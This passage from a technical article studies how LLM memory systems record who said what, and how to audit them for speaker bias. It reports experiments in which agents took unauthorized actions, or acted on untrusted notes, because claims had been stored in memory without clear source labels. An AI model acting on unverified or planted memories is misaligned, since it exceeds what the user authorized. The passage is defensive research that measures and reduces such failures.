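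Zhan and colleagues also tested a full pipeline in which software had to work out the labels. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the memories, and Qwen3.7-Max identified the message each one came from. A program converted that speaker's role into a label, and Gemini then handled the later request. With the labels, unauthorized actions fell from 59 of 350 cases (16.9%) to none. Gemini completed 139 of 350 authorized tasks without labels and 140 with them, about 40% either way.

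The starting rate was lower than 50.3% because the writer model often hadn't saved the unauthorized claim. Among the cases where it had, 42% led to an unauthorized action before labels were added. Task success stayed near 40% partly because labels can't restore details that the writer model left out.

The result of zero unauthorized actions comes from a favorable combination of models, because Zhan and colleagues chose Gemini 3.1 Pro to act after it followed labels best in validation tests. On the 70 pairs kept separate from model selection, unauthorized actions fell from 10 to none. In the earlier comparison, GPT-5.4 mini still acted without authorization in 33.1% of cases when it received a label and rule but no attribution in the sentence.

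### Why both results can be right

Kwon's "a user states" gives the source of a claim but no rule for whether a user's statement can establish clearance. Zhan and colleagues' labels supply that rule. Hedges don't need one, because "probably" already indicates that the claim may be false.

Wang and colleagues point out in their survey that a memory can influence an action without being evidence that justifies it. To use a source label well, a model has to know what that source can justify.

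Differences between models could also help explain the disagreement, but newer models alone don't resolve it. Kwon's main tests used older models. Zhan and colleagues used mostly newer ones, and with plain attribution their models still acted without authorization in 40.5% of cases.

*Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) found that source labels affect which memories a model uses. It tested six models from four companies in a simulated office, where a program labeled the user's statements as trusted and notes from outside documents as untrusted. When a model had both kinds of memory and used one, it chose the trusted one in all 990 cases. When only untrusted memories were available, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash acted on them in none of 566 cases, but GPT-6.1 Terra did so in 145 of 214 and Llama 4 Maverick in 347 of 349. Unlike "user" and "assistant", these labels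 express a judgment about whether to trust the source.

Sonnet 5.5 was less strict when it prepared drafts that would have no outside effect, using an untrusted memory in 74 of 156 cases. An ordinary chat answer is more like a draft than a payment, so a label that stops a model from making a wrong payment may not stop it from giving a misleading answer.

Software can enforce a rule that a model might not follow. In a small pilot, *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026), a small model's score fell from 45 to 32 correct answers out of 64 when it received five contradictory summaries, even though its input had source labels. When a program withheld the summaries, the score stayed at 45, which was inevitable because the model's input hadn't changed. This method works only if the program can identify what to withhold.

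Enforcement also takes some of users' time. In Motwani's simulation, it typically required one question or confirmation for each outside fact the agent needed to act on. Labels without enforcement led to more questions from the careful models, because the store merged the user's answers with untrusted notes and marked the result as untrusted. Sonnet 5.5 had to go back to the user 130 times, 55 of them about a detail the user had already supplied. This is another reason to store a user's claim and an assistant's reply as separate, linked items.

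A model might also defend its own earlier mistakes when a label names the assistant as their source. *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026) found some evidence against this. Models rated an answer slightly higher when it was labeled as their own than when it was labeled as another assistant's, but they corrected every wrong answer in the comparison under both labels. The study tested proposed answers in a prompt, not items in a memory store.

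### Four versions of the penicillin memory

Suppose the user who had the childhood rash returns a month later and asks, "Can I take amoxicillin?", which is a type of penicillin. A memory system could try any of these approaches:

| Approach | What the reader model receives |
|---|---|
| Source as plain text | "User states that they are allergic to penicillin." |
| Source with a rule | "User is allergic to penicillin. [User's report: may establish symptoms and history, but not a diagnosis]" |
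| Original doubt preserved | "User thinks they may be allergic to penicillin because of a childhood rash." |
| A second source | The same tentative note, plus the result of an allergy test |

Kwon's results suggest that many models would treat the first version like "User is allergic to penicillin". The second version specifies what the model may conclude. Zhan and colleagues' own rules would not do this, because they mark anything the user states as authorized. That suits a seating preference but would leave the supposed diagnosis unrestricted. A rule for factual claims would have to depend on what the claim is about as well as who made it, and none of these experiments tested such a rule.

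Preserving the user's doubt is the simplest improvement, because the writer model only has to keep what the user said. But the third version still omits what the assistant said. Adding "Assistant said many such rashes are not allergies and a test can tell" restores it. If a reader model ignores "Assistant said", little harm is done here because the statement is true.

Ignoring the attribution would do harm in the case of the mistaken tax deadline. Writing "Assistant said the deadline is June 30, but nobody has checked this" would probably work better than the attribution alone, though Kwon didn't test claims attributed to an assistant. Recording the correct date from the tax authority would be safer still.

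The allergy test likewise provides evidence unavailable to either speaker during the original conversation. If the reader model has no result, it can ask the user whether they took the test, but only if the memory mentions that they planned to. An instruction to distrust every memory might also produce a cautious answer about amoxicillin, but it could make the model question a user's vegetarian diet every time they asked for a recipe.

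## How to test a memory system for speaker bias

A reader model can use a hedge, a source label or an assistant's correction only if the writer model saved it. Developers can check what was saved by comparing the memory store with what each speaker said. But users and assistants say different kinds of things, so a difference in retention doesn't prove speaker bias. A swap test controls for content by attributing the same claim to different speakers. Developers can then compare later answers to see whether the differences in memory affect them.

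### Labeling the claims in a dialogue

The audit needs dialogues like those the system will handle, with their role labels intact. An annotator, or a model whose work people check, splits every message into single claims. For each claim, the annotator records who made it, whether they hedged it, whether it concerns the user or the world in general, and how the other speaker responded. If a claim corrects an earlier one, the annotator links the two.

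The penicillin dialogue contains five claims:

| Claim | Speaker | Hedged | Subject | Other speaker's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user is allergic to penicillin | User | Yes | The user | Questions it |
| The user had a rash as a child | User | No | The user | Accepts it |
| Many such rashes are not allergies | Assistant | No | General | "Perhaps" |
| A test can tell | Assistant | No | General | Plans to ask about a test |
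| The user will ask about a test | User | No | The user | None |

The claim about childhood rashes corrects the first claim. The response is the hardest label to assign, because "I'll ask about a test" could mean that the user accepts that a test can give an answer, or only that they are willing to ask about one. Two people should therefore label a sample independently and publish how often they agree.

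### Measures for each speaker

The next step is to match the claims to the store. A stored item may combine several claims or hold only part of one, so the matcher should compare each claim with the whole store and accept paraphrases.

Let *C*(*s*) be the set of claims that speaker *s* made. For each claim *i*, let *m*ᵢ be 1 if the store contains it and 0 if not. The retention rate is

Retention(*s*) = Σ *m*ᵢ / |*C*(*s*)|

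where the sum, like the next two, covers all of that speaker's claims. Let *a*ᵢ be 1 if the store credits the claim to someone who made or endorsed it. Then

Correct attribution(*s*) = Σ *m*ᵢ*a*ᵢ / Σ *m*ᵢ

Claims with no source and claims with the wrong source both lower this score, so an audit should also count each kind separately. "Many childhood rashes are not allergies" is true without a speaker's name, while "User believes many childhood rashes are not allergies" is false.

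For hedges, let *h*ᵢ be 1 if the speaker hedged the claim and *g*ᵢ be 1 if the stored version keeps the doubt:

Hedges kept(*s*) = Σ *h*ᵢ*m*ᵢ*g*ᵢ / Σ *h*ᵢ*m*ᵢ

For corrections, take every pair in which speaker *s* makes a claim *j* that corrects the other speaker's claim *i*:

Corrections kept(*s*) = Σ *m*ᵢ*m*ⱼ / Σ *m*ᵢ

The denominator includes only corrected claims that reached the store. If the system dropped both the claim and its correction, a later model has no mistaken claim to follow.

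Three of the invented notes on the penicillin dialogue would score as follows:

| Stored note | User's claims kept | Assistant's claims kept | Assistant's claims credited to the user | Hedge kept | Correction kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The faithful two-sided note | 3 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | Yes | Yes |
| "User is allergic to penicillin." | 1 of 3 | 0 of 2 | None stored | No | No |
| "User suspects a penicillin allergy after a childhood rash, but believes that many such rashes are not allergies and that a test can tell." | 2 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | Yes | Yes |

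The third note would look very favorable to the assistant if we measured only retention, but the attribution count shows that it credits the assistant's words to the user. An annotator who took "I'll ask about a test" as acceptance would count one misattribution instead of two.

These measures are worth calculating both for the full store and for the items the system retrieves for a later question. In *MemAudit*, Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026) made this comparison with 50 simulated users, each with 31 hidden facts that the user could reveal while getting help with ordinary tasks. A model then tried to reconstruct the facts from the stored memories. With Mem0, it recovered 66% of the disclosed facts from the full store, but only 48% from the five items that Mem0's search returned for each fact. If an assistant's correction is in the store but the search doesn't return it, the developer needs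 to fix the search, not the extraction prompt.

### Building the swap test

AuthMem-Bench's pairs are a good template for the swap test, although most of their non-user claims come from tools. To compare users with assistants, a developer writes two versions of a dialogue that differ only in who makes a claim. For example, in a chat about a trip, the user might write "The Brenholt ferry doesn't take dogs on Sundays" in one version and the assistant might write it in the other, with nobody commenting on it in either.

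Zhan and colleagues accept a pair only if the claim contains a value that appears in just one message of each version and nowhere else in the original dialogue. A separate review scores each pair on criteria such as whether the claim means the same in both versions and fits the conversation, and they keep only pairs that score at least 4 out of 5. An invented name like Brenholt also helps, because a writer model can't leave the claim out as common knowledge and the name is easy to find in the store.

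Self-descriptions are harder to swap between speakers than general facts. The user's "My home city is Asterhaven" becomes the assistant's "Your home city is Asterhaven", and the assistant needs a plausible reason to know this. Each version should also go into its own empty memory store, so that the first can't affect what the system does with the second.

### A worked example with 200 pairs

Suppose a developer runs 200 pairs and gets these invented results:

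| | Assistant's version stored | Assistant's version not stored | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's version stored | 40 | 84 | 124 |
| User's version not stored | 12 | 64 | 76 |
| Total | 52 | 148 | 200 |

The system retained 124 of 200 claims (62%) when the user made them and 52 (26%) when the assistant did, a gap of 36 percentage points. Claims with the same result in both versions don't affect the gap, so it also equals (84 − 12)/200, where 84 is the number of claims retained only when the user made them and 12 is the number retained only when the assistant did.

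The uncertainty also depends mainly on the pairs with different results. Let *b* = 84, *c* = 12 and *n* = 200. The standard error of the gap is

SE = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n* = √(96 − 25.92) / 200 = 0.042

The 95% interval is 0.36 ± 1.96 × 0.042, or about 28 to 44 points.

McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain the gap. If the speaker made no difference, the 96 pairs with different results should split about 48 each way, with a standard deviation of √96/2 = 4.9. The observed 84 is more than seven standard deviations above 48, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

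A test with the same proportions but only 50 pairs would be much less precise, with an interval of about 20 to 52 points.

The calculation assumes that the pairs are independent, but they may not be if a developer inserts several claims into the same dialogue. Zhan and colleagues allow for this with a bootstrap. They draw 50 dialogues at random with replacement from their original 50, keep all the pairs from each dialogue together, and recalculate the result. They repeat this 10,000 times and take the middle 95% of the results. If the 200 invented pairs came from 50 dialogues with four pairs each, and results within a dialogue had a correlation of 0.2, the standard error would grow by a factor of √(1 + 3 × 0.2) = 1.26. The interval would then be about 26 to 46 points.

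The same pairs can measure misattribution. If the store presented 30 of the 52 retained assistant claims as the user's, the misattribution rate would be 58% of retained claims and 15% of all 200. Both figures are useful because a system that saves no assistant claims cannot misattribute any.

### Turn order, length, topic and endorsement

The user and the assistant speak in separate turns, so one of their claims has to come first. If the user's always did, a preference for early text would look like a preference for users. To avoid this, the developer can put the user's claim one message before the assistant's in half of the pairs and one message after it in the other half. If the preference for the user is *p* and the advantage of coming earlier is *q*, the two halves will show gaps of *p* + *q* and *p* − *q*, which average to *p*.

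Differences in message length can also make a memory system appear to favor one speaker. *MemFail* (Garg, Song et al., 2026) found that Mem0 stored one-sentence preferences accurately but missed details from descriptions of about 300 tokens. An assistant's claims could likewise be lost just because its replies are long. The two messages that may carry the claim should therefore be similar in length and in the number of other claims they contain. A second run with natural lengths would show what happens in ordinary use.

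A cruder check swaps the role labels throughout the dialogue without changing the text. This keeps order and length constant, but it makes sense only if either speaker could have written every message.

Topic needs separate results, because a developer may want the system to prefer the user on some subjects. Suppose half of the 200 invented pairs were self-descriptions and half were general facts:

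| Kind of claim | Stored in both versions | Only the user's | Only the assistant's | Neither | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-descriptions | 22 | 58 | 2 | 18 | 56 points |
| General facts | 18 | 26 | 10 | 46 | 16 points |

Users are authorities on themselves, which could justify the 56-point gap but not the 16-point gap on general facts (interval about 5 to 27 points). Corrections are often general facts, so the smaller gap may be more worrying.

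To separate the effect of endorsement from that of the speaker, a test can compare the gap between speakers across three sets of pairs. The other speaker should ignore the claim in one set, accept it in another and reject it in the third, with the same response whoever made the claim. Both versions in a pair should also perform the same kind of act. "Let's use paper receipts" is a proposal from either speaker, but "I've decided on paper receipts" is a decision that only the user can make. Acceptance changes the correct attribution, because "User decided on paper receipts" becomes true once the user agrees to the assistant's proposal.

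### Checking the judge model

A model usually decides whether the store contains each claim, and its mistakes can hide a gap or create one. People need to label a sample to measure two error rates. Sensitivity, *Se*, is the share of claims really in the store that the judge finds. Specificity, *Sp*, is the share of missing claims that it correctly reports as missing. The corrected retention rate is

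Corrected rate = (observed rate + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)

Human labels published for DyadMem show how much a judge's errors can affect the results. Tao and colleagues compared GPT-5-mini's grades with people's on 5,935 answers. The model accepted 1,779 of the 2,176 answers that people accepted (82%) and rejected 3,356 of the 3,759 that people rejected (89%). Correcting for those error rates would change the invented retention rates from 62% and 26% to 72% and 22%, widening the gap from 36 to 51 points. These error rates are only an illustration, because the DyadMem judge graded answers rather than memory items.

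Judging errors that affect both versions equally make a real gap look smaller, but unequal errors can create a gap where none exists. Suppose the system retains half of the claims in both versions. If the judge finds 95% of the retained user claims but only 75% of the retained assistant claims, and makes no other mistakes, the measured retention rates will be 47.5% for user claims and 37.5% for assistant claims. This could happen if the judge often failed to recognize "Assistant mentioned that..." as a match. People should therefore label a random sample from each version and calculate the judge's error rates separately for each.

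It also helps to give the judge only the claim and the memory store at first, then reveal the speaker when it scores attribution. In AuthMem-Bench, the judge isn't told which model wrote the memories, but its prompt identifies the version and the claim's original source.

Each measure needs its own human check because some judgments are much easier than others. Garg and colleagues checked 364 of GPT-5-mini's decisions about where a memory had failed, and 98.4% agreed with human labels. Ma and colleagues' pipeline agreed with people on whether a fact had come up in the dialogue in 71 of 86 cases (83%). Finding the name Brenholt in a store should be easy, but deciding whether a paraphrase keeps the doubt in "perhaps" will be harder.

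### Comparing later answers

The last part of the test uses dialogues in which one speaker corrects the other. In a new session, a model answers a neutral question on the subject given no memory, the full transcript, or the stored memory, as in MIST. The effect of using memory instead of the transcript is *S*(memory) − *S*(transcript), where *S* is the sycophancy rate. The transcript and the memory should appear under the same heading, because the heading above the text also affected answers in MIST.

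A fourth condition, in which the developer gives the reader model a faithful, handwritten note covering both speakers, can help locate the fault. If answers are good with this note and poor with the system's own memory, the problem lies in writing or retrieving the memory. If they are poor with both, the reader model is at least part of the problem. DyadMem makes a similar comparison by testing each model with reference memories and with its own store.

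In MIST's main dialogues, the user makes the mistake. A test for speaker bias should also include versions with the roles swapped, in which the assistant makes the same mistake and the user corrects it. If later answers repeat the user's mistakes much more often than the assistant's, the bias in the memory store is affecting the answers.

Measuring success at ordinary tasks can't replace asking these questions. In MemAudit, agents completed more than 99.8% of their tasks with every memory system tested and with no memory.

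The form of the question also affects the results. In *MemUse*, Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara (2026) studied 40 people who wrote to an AI diary companion over four months. They collected 72 moments when a user referred to an earlier conversation, then tested GPT-4.1-mini with all the earlier turns in its input. The model correctly answered 78.8% of direct questions about the relevant facts, but mentioned only 7.9% of those facts in its natural replies. In one case, a user planned to relax with music the assistant had recommended. The model wished them a peaceful moment without naming any of the artists, though it could name them when asked.

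An auditor who only chats with a system may conclude that it has lost information it can still retrieve. Direct questions are better for testing what it can retrieve, and ordinary requests are better for testing whether that information changes its behavior.

### Auditing a product from outside

Data exports give outside researchers the closest view of real memories. Dash and colleagues found saved memories in ChatGPT exports by searching for messages from a tool called "bio". Each message links to its parent, and they followed these links back to the user message that had triggered the memory. Researchers could apply the per-speaker measures to the same conversations. OpenAI has since changed how ChatGPT assembles memories, so newer exports may not contain equivalent records.

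If a memory system has a visible memory page, an auditor can plant a harmless claim in a chat and check whether it appears there. Getting the assistant to make the same claim is harder, so the auditor can let the assistant go first. In one new account, the auditor asks for a quiz-team name and changes the subject when the assistant offers one, such as "Copper Heron". In a second new account, the auditor writes "One quiz-team name could be Copper Heron" and changes the subject in the same way. Both accounts then contain the same unaccepted proposal from different speakers. The assistant's other replies will vary, so the chats match less closely than in a developer's test, and the auditor will need many pairs.

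The auditor shouldn't ask the assistant to remember the name, since an explicit request could cause it to be saved no matter who proposed it. Health and other sensitive subjects are also a poor choice. According to Dash and colleagues, OpenAI's policy is that ChatGPT should not store sensitive information unless the user asks, so an illness might be missing from memory because it is sensitive rather than because of who mentioned it.

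After checking the page, the auditor asks in a new chat which quiz-team names came up earlier. Asking about a few names that never came up shows how often the model wrongly confirms a name. If the model produces "Copper Heron" although the page doesn't list it, the product must have another source, such as a hidden summary or a search of old chats. Turning off access to chat history, if the product allows it, can help show which of these it is. If the name is missing from both the page and the answer, the writer model may have left it out, the search may have failed to retrieve it, or the reader model may have failed to use it.

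Encrypted compaction limits an audit further because the developer can't read the compacted text. The developer can still compact both versions of a test dialogue and ask the model about the planted claim. If the model answers correctly, the claim survived, since a model is very unlikely to guess an invented name, but a wrong answer doesn't show where the claim was lost.

A developer can also use swapped pairs to test attribution without reading the summary, by asking the model who made the claim. A model that guesses from the kind of statement will give the same answer for both versions, so it will be right about only one and score 50%.

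OpenAI's sample output includes a user message in plain text. If the compaction service also keeps the message with the planted claim in plain text, the user's version will survive regardless of what the encrypted item contains. The test would then measure the bias of the whole output but reveal little about the encrypted item.

### What existing tests of memory systems measure

Several benchmarks already test the stages of a memory system separately. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) scores extraction, updating and question answering on long dialogues between an assistant and 20 simulated users. The dialogues include 2,648 planted false memories that the assistant mentions and the user never confirms. In one example, the assistant says that Linda and Mark, the user's friends, supported the user, who thanks it and mentions Linda and Joseph.

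A system's "false memory resistance" is the share of these planted claims that it ignores. Subtracting that share from 100% gives the last column of this table, which covers five systems on the shorter version of the benchmark:

| System | Reference memories captured | Assistant's false claims stored |
|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 42.9% | 43.2% |
| Mem0 with a graph | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Memobase | 14.6% | 19.2% |
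| MemOS | 74.1% | 55.1% |
| Supermemory | 41.5% | 48.2% |

Four of the five systems stored the assistant's false claims at least as often as they captured correct memories. Mem0 had kept little of what the assistant said in MIST. Both of its results fit an extractor that selects by subject, because the false claims here are about the user, while MIST's corrections are mostly about the world. Some of the planted claims may have been wrongly scored as stored, because they closely resemble true ones.

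A system can also show high resistance to false claims because it stores very little. On a longer version of the test, padded with irrelevant dialogue, Mem0 ignored 87.7% of the false claims but captured only 3.2% of the reference memories. Newer extractors capture far more. Kang and colleagues report that the larger of their two models captured 96.6% on the shorter version.

Chen and colleagues come closest to reporting a result for one speaker with false memory resistance, but this measure covers only false statements by the assistant, with no matching set from the user. They divide their other extraction results by whether a memory concerns the user's traits, events or relationships, rather than by speaker. Their scoring instructions also treat hedges unevenly. A memory stored with "might" usually gets half credit if the reference memory is definite, but no rule covers a tentative remark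 stored as fact.

MemAudit, which Tao and colleagues cite as MemProbe, covers only facts about the user. It can show whether a system failed to save a fact or to retrieve it, but it doesn't score memory of the assistant's advice or corrections. DyadMem separates questions about the user from questions about how the assistant should work with them. On average, open-weight models correctly answered 40% of the first kind and 55% of the second, but the questions are divided by subject, not by speaker, since either speaker's words can supply an answer.

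Garg and colleagues classify each failure in MemFail as an error of storage, summary, retrieval or reasoning. Some of their questions depend on a condition that a summary might drop, just as it might drop a hedge. For example, one fictional character draws elaborate maps only after a negotiation. The benchmark's storage check accepts a fact even if the system has attributed it to the wrong person. A misattributed claim would count as a summary error only if the judge considered the speaker an important detail.

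Another MemFail example suggests what a measure by speaker could add. The system had to remember that a captain recites a naval proverb only when someone offers him black tea. It stored three "candidate" proverbs but lost the condition about tea. The original statement contains no proverbs, so they probably came from an assistant's reply. MemFail records the lost condition but doesn't measure the assistant's text that the system kept.

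None of these benchmarks reports retention separately for the user and the assistant. HaluMem and DyadMem already have dialogues with role labels and reference memories, so researchers could label who made each claim and recalculate the results by speaker. They could also turn MemFail into a swap test by putting each description once in a user's message and once in an assistant's, then comparing the errors.
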